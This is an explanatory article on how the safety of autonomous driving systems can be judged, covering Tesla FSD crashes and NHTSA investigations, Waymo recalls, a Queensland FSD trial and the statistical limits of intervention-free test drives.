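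That objection applies less to planners that output a path, because other software can check the path. But Waymo's validation layer is also partly learned. If it relied on the same description of the scene as the planner, and that description left out a tarpaulin, it would approve a path across the tarpaulin.

Mobileye uses end-to-end models as components of a larger system, which it says is easier to inspect and verify. According to CBINEWS's *解析长尾挑战* (2026), the company argues that collecting more data from ordinary driving brings diminishing returns on rare events. Its tool Meteor therefore looks for recurring failures. In one example, the system missed a hazard on the road. Meteor suggested that the model gives too little weight to small, low objects that blend into the road surface, then searched the company's recordings for similar scenes to test this explanation and provide training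 examples. Another tool, Genario, renders variations of such scenes with different objects, weather and light.

This approach could help with a tarpaulin lying flat on the road, but Mobileye doesn't intend Meteor for events that are almost impossible to reproduce. The article gives no figures for how much the tools improve driving.

NVIDIA combines two complete planners, a conventional "classical stack" and one based on Alpamayo, the model that writes a reason before it plans. An arbitration layer compares their paths and picks one, according to 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on an industry event in Japan. NVIDIA argues that models trained to imitate ordinary driving struggle with cases absent from their training, and that reasoning should help. The newest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, which NVIDIA reduces to about 2 billion for use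 in a car.

One planner can compensate for the other's mistake only if the arbitration layer selects the better path. Behind the lorry, the classical stack might plan to drive on while the reasoning stack plans to brake. If the arbitration layer has no evidence of the tarpaulin, it may wrongly reject the plan to brake.

At the same event, Yuji Fujita of the consultancy PwC said that most developers now combine end-to-end learning with rules that enforce safety limits. Developers may choose this design as much because engineers can verify it and regulators will accept it as because it drives better.

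### Two Teslas that stopped on freeways

At about 9.25 p.m. on 6 October 2025, a Tesla Model 3 was standing still in the centre lane of an interstate in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into another lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. Just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, another Model 3 was standing still on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, when a pickup truck hit it from behind. Its driver also died.

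US manufacturers must report serious crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The news site Electrek matched both crashes to Tesla's reports. For the Arizona crash, Tesla reported that it had verified that driver assistance was on, and it gave the car's speed as 0 mph and the weather as clear (Lambert, 2026, *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*).

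Tesla redacted the parts of the public reports that might explain why the cars had stopped. According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), it withheld the account of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. A car might stop because its software reacts to an obstacle that isn't there, because a component fails, or because the driver has stopped responding. The public reports don't show which explanation is correct.

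They don't establish that FSD was on. Tesla's basic Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane on a freeway, could have been on instead, so there is no basis for blaming these deaths on end-to-end learning.

A crash in Batavia, Illinois, in March 2026 points more directly to FSD. According to *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026), a Tesla Model Y was turning left at 24 mph when it collided with an oncoming pickup, killing a passenger. Basic Autopilot cannot make such a turn, so FSD was probably on. But Tesla again redacted its account, and the driver may have intervened.

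A Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal accident investigators found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, identifies that system as FSD. A record that driver assistance was on is therefore not enough to show that it caused a crash. The same is true of the three other fatal crashes that Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

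### Federal investigations of FSD

Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes involving Tesla's FSD in glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which usually comes before a recall. It now covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

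FSD includes software that should detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either did not detect the problem or gave no warning until just before the impact. NHTSA found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's records, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

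The warning, a readiness signal, relied on the same cameras as the driving software, so glare could impair both at once. A separate sensor might have helped. NHTSA is examining Tesla's 2021 decision to stop using radar, and in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) it asks for background on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

The findings so far concern the sensors and the warning more than end-to-end learning. A modular system with only cameras would have faced the same glare. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before the 2024 release that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe as Tesla's first true end-to-end version.

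Another investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and changing into oncoming lanes. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* lists this investigation as still active.

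A link to end-to-end learning is more plausible here, because a policy trained to copy human driving can learn to follow the car in front instead of obeying the traffic light. This is only a possible explanation, since NHTSA has not published a cause. If FSD recorded an explicit estimate of the light's colour, investigators could tell whether the software misread the light or read it correctly and drove on anyway.

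### Waymo's construction zones, floods and school buses

Waymo's cars have more sensors and more explicit checks, but they have also made serious mistakes in unusual situations. In April 2026, six of them drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

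Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because of how they behaved in freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error. Waymo's engineers may know which occurred in each case, but the report doesn't identify it, and the field for the cause is blank.

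By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had new software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. Waymo had restricted freeway driving after the May events and began resuming it on 25 June. It also made changes to help it identify planned construction zones in advance and to let remote staff do more if a car enters one. The recall report gives no figures for how well these measures work.

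The cause is clearer in an earlier recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car had therefore perceived the hazard but responded wrongly. Waymo's first remedy was to restrict where and when its cars drive, using weather data and changes to its maps.

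The car detected the water but still took the wrong action, just as TransFuser did after mapping the bend accurately. Detecting the water may still have made the failure easier to diagnose, because Waymo could quickly rule out that the car had missed it.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a December 2025 recall of Waymo's cars, which stopped for school buses but set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The report also mentions a possible contributor, a feature that keeps the cars from holding up priority vehicles. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, but NHTSA has since found that most of the incidents in its investigation happened after that date. In November 2026, the agency opened a review of whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

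Waymo does not use pure end-to-end learning, so that approach can't have caused these failures. The failures show that laser scanners, maps and explicit checks don't prevent every failure in rare situations. They don't show how often such a system fails compared with Tesla's, because Waymo's large learned models may also have contributed and the reports don't give the share of driving that involved these situations.

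### Waymo's overall safety record

Waymo's overall record may be much better than this list of failures suggests. Its cars have driven more than 200 million driverless miles, and the company says its safety data show that they already make roads safer in the cities where they operate.

This claim is consistent with the recalls. A car can be very good at preventing common crashes, for example because it never gets tired, and still respond badly to a flooded road. Entering a closed lane also doesn't count as a crash if the car hits nothing. A good overall record is therefore weak evidence of robustness in situations as rare as a falling load.

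The claim comes from Waymo. To test it, researchers would have to compare its cars with human drivers on similar roads at similar times. Over 200 million miles, a large difference in injury crashes would probably not be due to chance. But the difference would reflect the whole service, including its sensors, maps, restrictions and remote staff, so it would not show how much the separate validation layer or any other part contributes.

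### A hundred days in Queensland

In *100 days behind the wheel of a self-driving car*, Zheng (2026) and colleagues used FSD in a single Tesla Model Y every day for more than 100 days on roads in Queensland, Australia. They intervened at least once on every trip and recorded more than 500 safety-critical events, in which the driver had to intervene or the car showed an important limitation.

Zheng still found that FSD often drove more smoothly and precisely than a person would. Its errors were unlike those of an experienced driver. The car weaved at the same small bridge almost every time, although the researchers had hardly noticed anything unusual there. At a railway crossing, the driver had to brake hard because the car might otherwise have stopped on the tracks. When two lanes merged, neither FSD nor the other driver slowed down, so the researcher had to step in. FSD also struggled with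 complex roundabouts and mistook people on electric scooters for pedestrians.

Speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as those near schools, required intervention more than 90% of the time. In one case, the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, long after school hours. The right speed depends on the time of day as well as the sign, so a policy that learns mainly from images may have trouble inferring it. An explicit state for whether the limit is in force should help, provided the system reads the hours correctly.

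In October 2026, the US regulator NHTSA opened a petition with a similar complaint, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos among the evidence. The agency has only agreed to consider the petition, which doesn't yet confirm a defect.

The Queensland trial gives a useful list of recurring weaknesses, but it tested one model of car in one region and did not compare it with another system. The published account does not give the total distance driven, so the 500 events cannot be converted into a rate per kilometre. Observers also cannot tell whether the car wove at the bridge because it misread the markings or because it planned badly.

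### What 200 kilometres can prove

A much more favourable result comes from Shanghai. *World Modeling for Physical AI* (Chitta, 2026) reports that an end-to-end policy developed with a method called World Engine drove 200 kilometres there without manual intervention. The drive included construction zones, rain, poor light and pedestrians who were hidden at first.

The policy first learned by imitation. Its developers then reconstructed recorded scenes in a simulator, used a model of traffic behaviour to add dangerous events such as cut-ins, and trained the policy further with reinforcement learning. Chitta notes that imitation remained the main source of improvement, and that the traffic model generated boxes and paths instead of camera images. The structured prediction helped create training scenes, so the drive does not test a policy that predicts the future while driving.

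A simple formula shows how little a drive without interventions can prove. Let $p$ be the probability that the driver has to intervene in any given kilometre. If the kilometres are independent, the probability of no interventions in $n$ kilometres is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}.$$

The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$e^{-pn}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

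Statisticians call this the rule of three. With $n=200$, the limit is 0.015 interventions per kilometre, or one every 67 kilometres. A policy that needed help that often would still complete 200 kilometres without intervention one time in 20.

| Distance without an event | 95% upper limit on the event rate |
|---|---|
| 200 km | one per 67 km |
| 10,000 km | one per 3,300 km |
| 3 million km | one per million km |

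To show that a policy causes a serious crash less than once per million kilometres, developers would need to drive 3 million kilometres without one. That is 15,000 times the distance driven in Shanghai, or nearly seven years of non-stop driving at 50 km/h. The Shanghai drive is even weaker evidence about how the policy handles rare hazards, because a car would encounter a hazard that occurs once per million kilometres on only about one in 5,000 drives of that length.

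The formula also assumes that the software, roads and conditions stay the same, so strictly speaking, the count starts again after every major software update. If developers make several drives and publish only the best one, the true limit is higher than the formula gives.

Even Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to show with 95% confidence that they have fewer fatal crashes per mile than US drivers. If they had driven 200 million miles without a fatal crash, the upper 95% confidence limit would be 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is higher than the average for US drivers. Injury crashes are much more frequent, so the same distance allows a firmer conclusion about them.

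### Why the designs cannot yet be ranked

Tesla's FSD and Waymo's robotaxis are the two systems with the most public data, but they differ in nearly everything that could affect a crash rate.

| | Waymo's robotaxis | FSD in private Teslas |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | cameras, laser scanners, radar | cameras |
| Human help | remote staff | driver in the car |
| Roads | areas and conditions that Waymo selects | roads where the driver turns FSD on |

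A supervised system can crash less often than a driverless one even if its software makes more dangerous errors, because its driver corrects most of them. For example, if a supervised system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 kilometres and its driver corrects 99% of them, it will crash once every 100,000 kilometres. A driverless system that makes such an error every 50,000 kilometres, with nobody to correct it, will crash twice as often, although its software is 50 times less likely to make the error.

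Tesla has presented FSD as far safer than human driving, with claims such as "10x safer" and 85% fewer crashes. In a letter to NHTSA published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal object that Tesla reached such figures by comparing crashes in which its own airbags opened with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. They also object that Tesla compared its cars with the average US fleet, which is much older, so other modern safety features may account for part of the difference.

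The senators add that Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if FSD was on within the five seconds before impact, whereas the federal limit is 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before impact, the crash appears in the federal data but not in Tesla's. Severe crashes can also destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla. The letter is political and draws heavily on a Reuters investigation, but anyone can check the definitions the senators object to.

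The federal reports cannot replace Tesla's figures because NHTSA does not require manufacturers to report the miles driven with driver assistance. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculates that Tesla accounts for about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, but believes that its customers also drive more miles with such systems than any other company's. A company with 85% of the crashes would have nearly six times the crash rate of the others if it had 50% of the miles, but a lower rate than theirs if it had 95%.

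Unlike GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota, Tesla also redacts the description of almost every crash, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a Tesla crash involved an unfamiliar object, a blinded camera or a driver's mistake. The Dutch regulator approved FSD in April 2026 but, as Popa reports, sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, including FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. With those figures, NHTSA could calculate a crash rate for FSD and, if the roads were similar, compare it with the rate for manual driving in similar cars. The comparison would not separate the effect of end-to-end learning from the effect of using only cameras.
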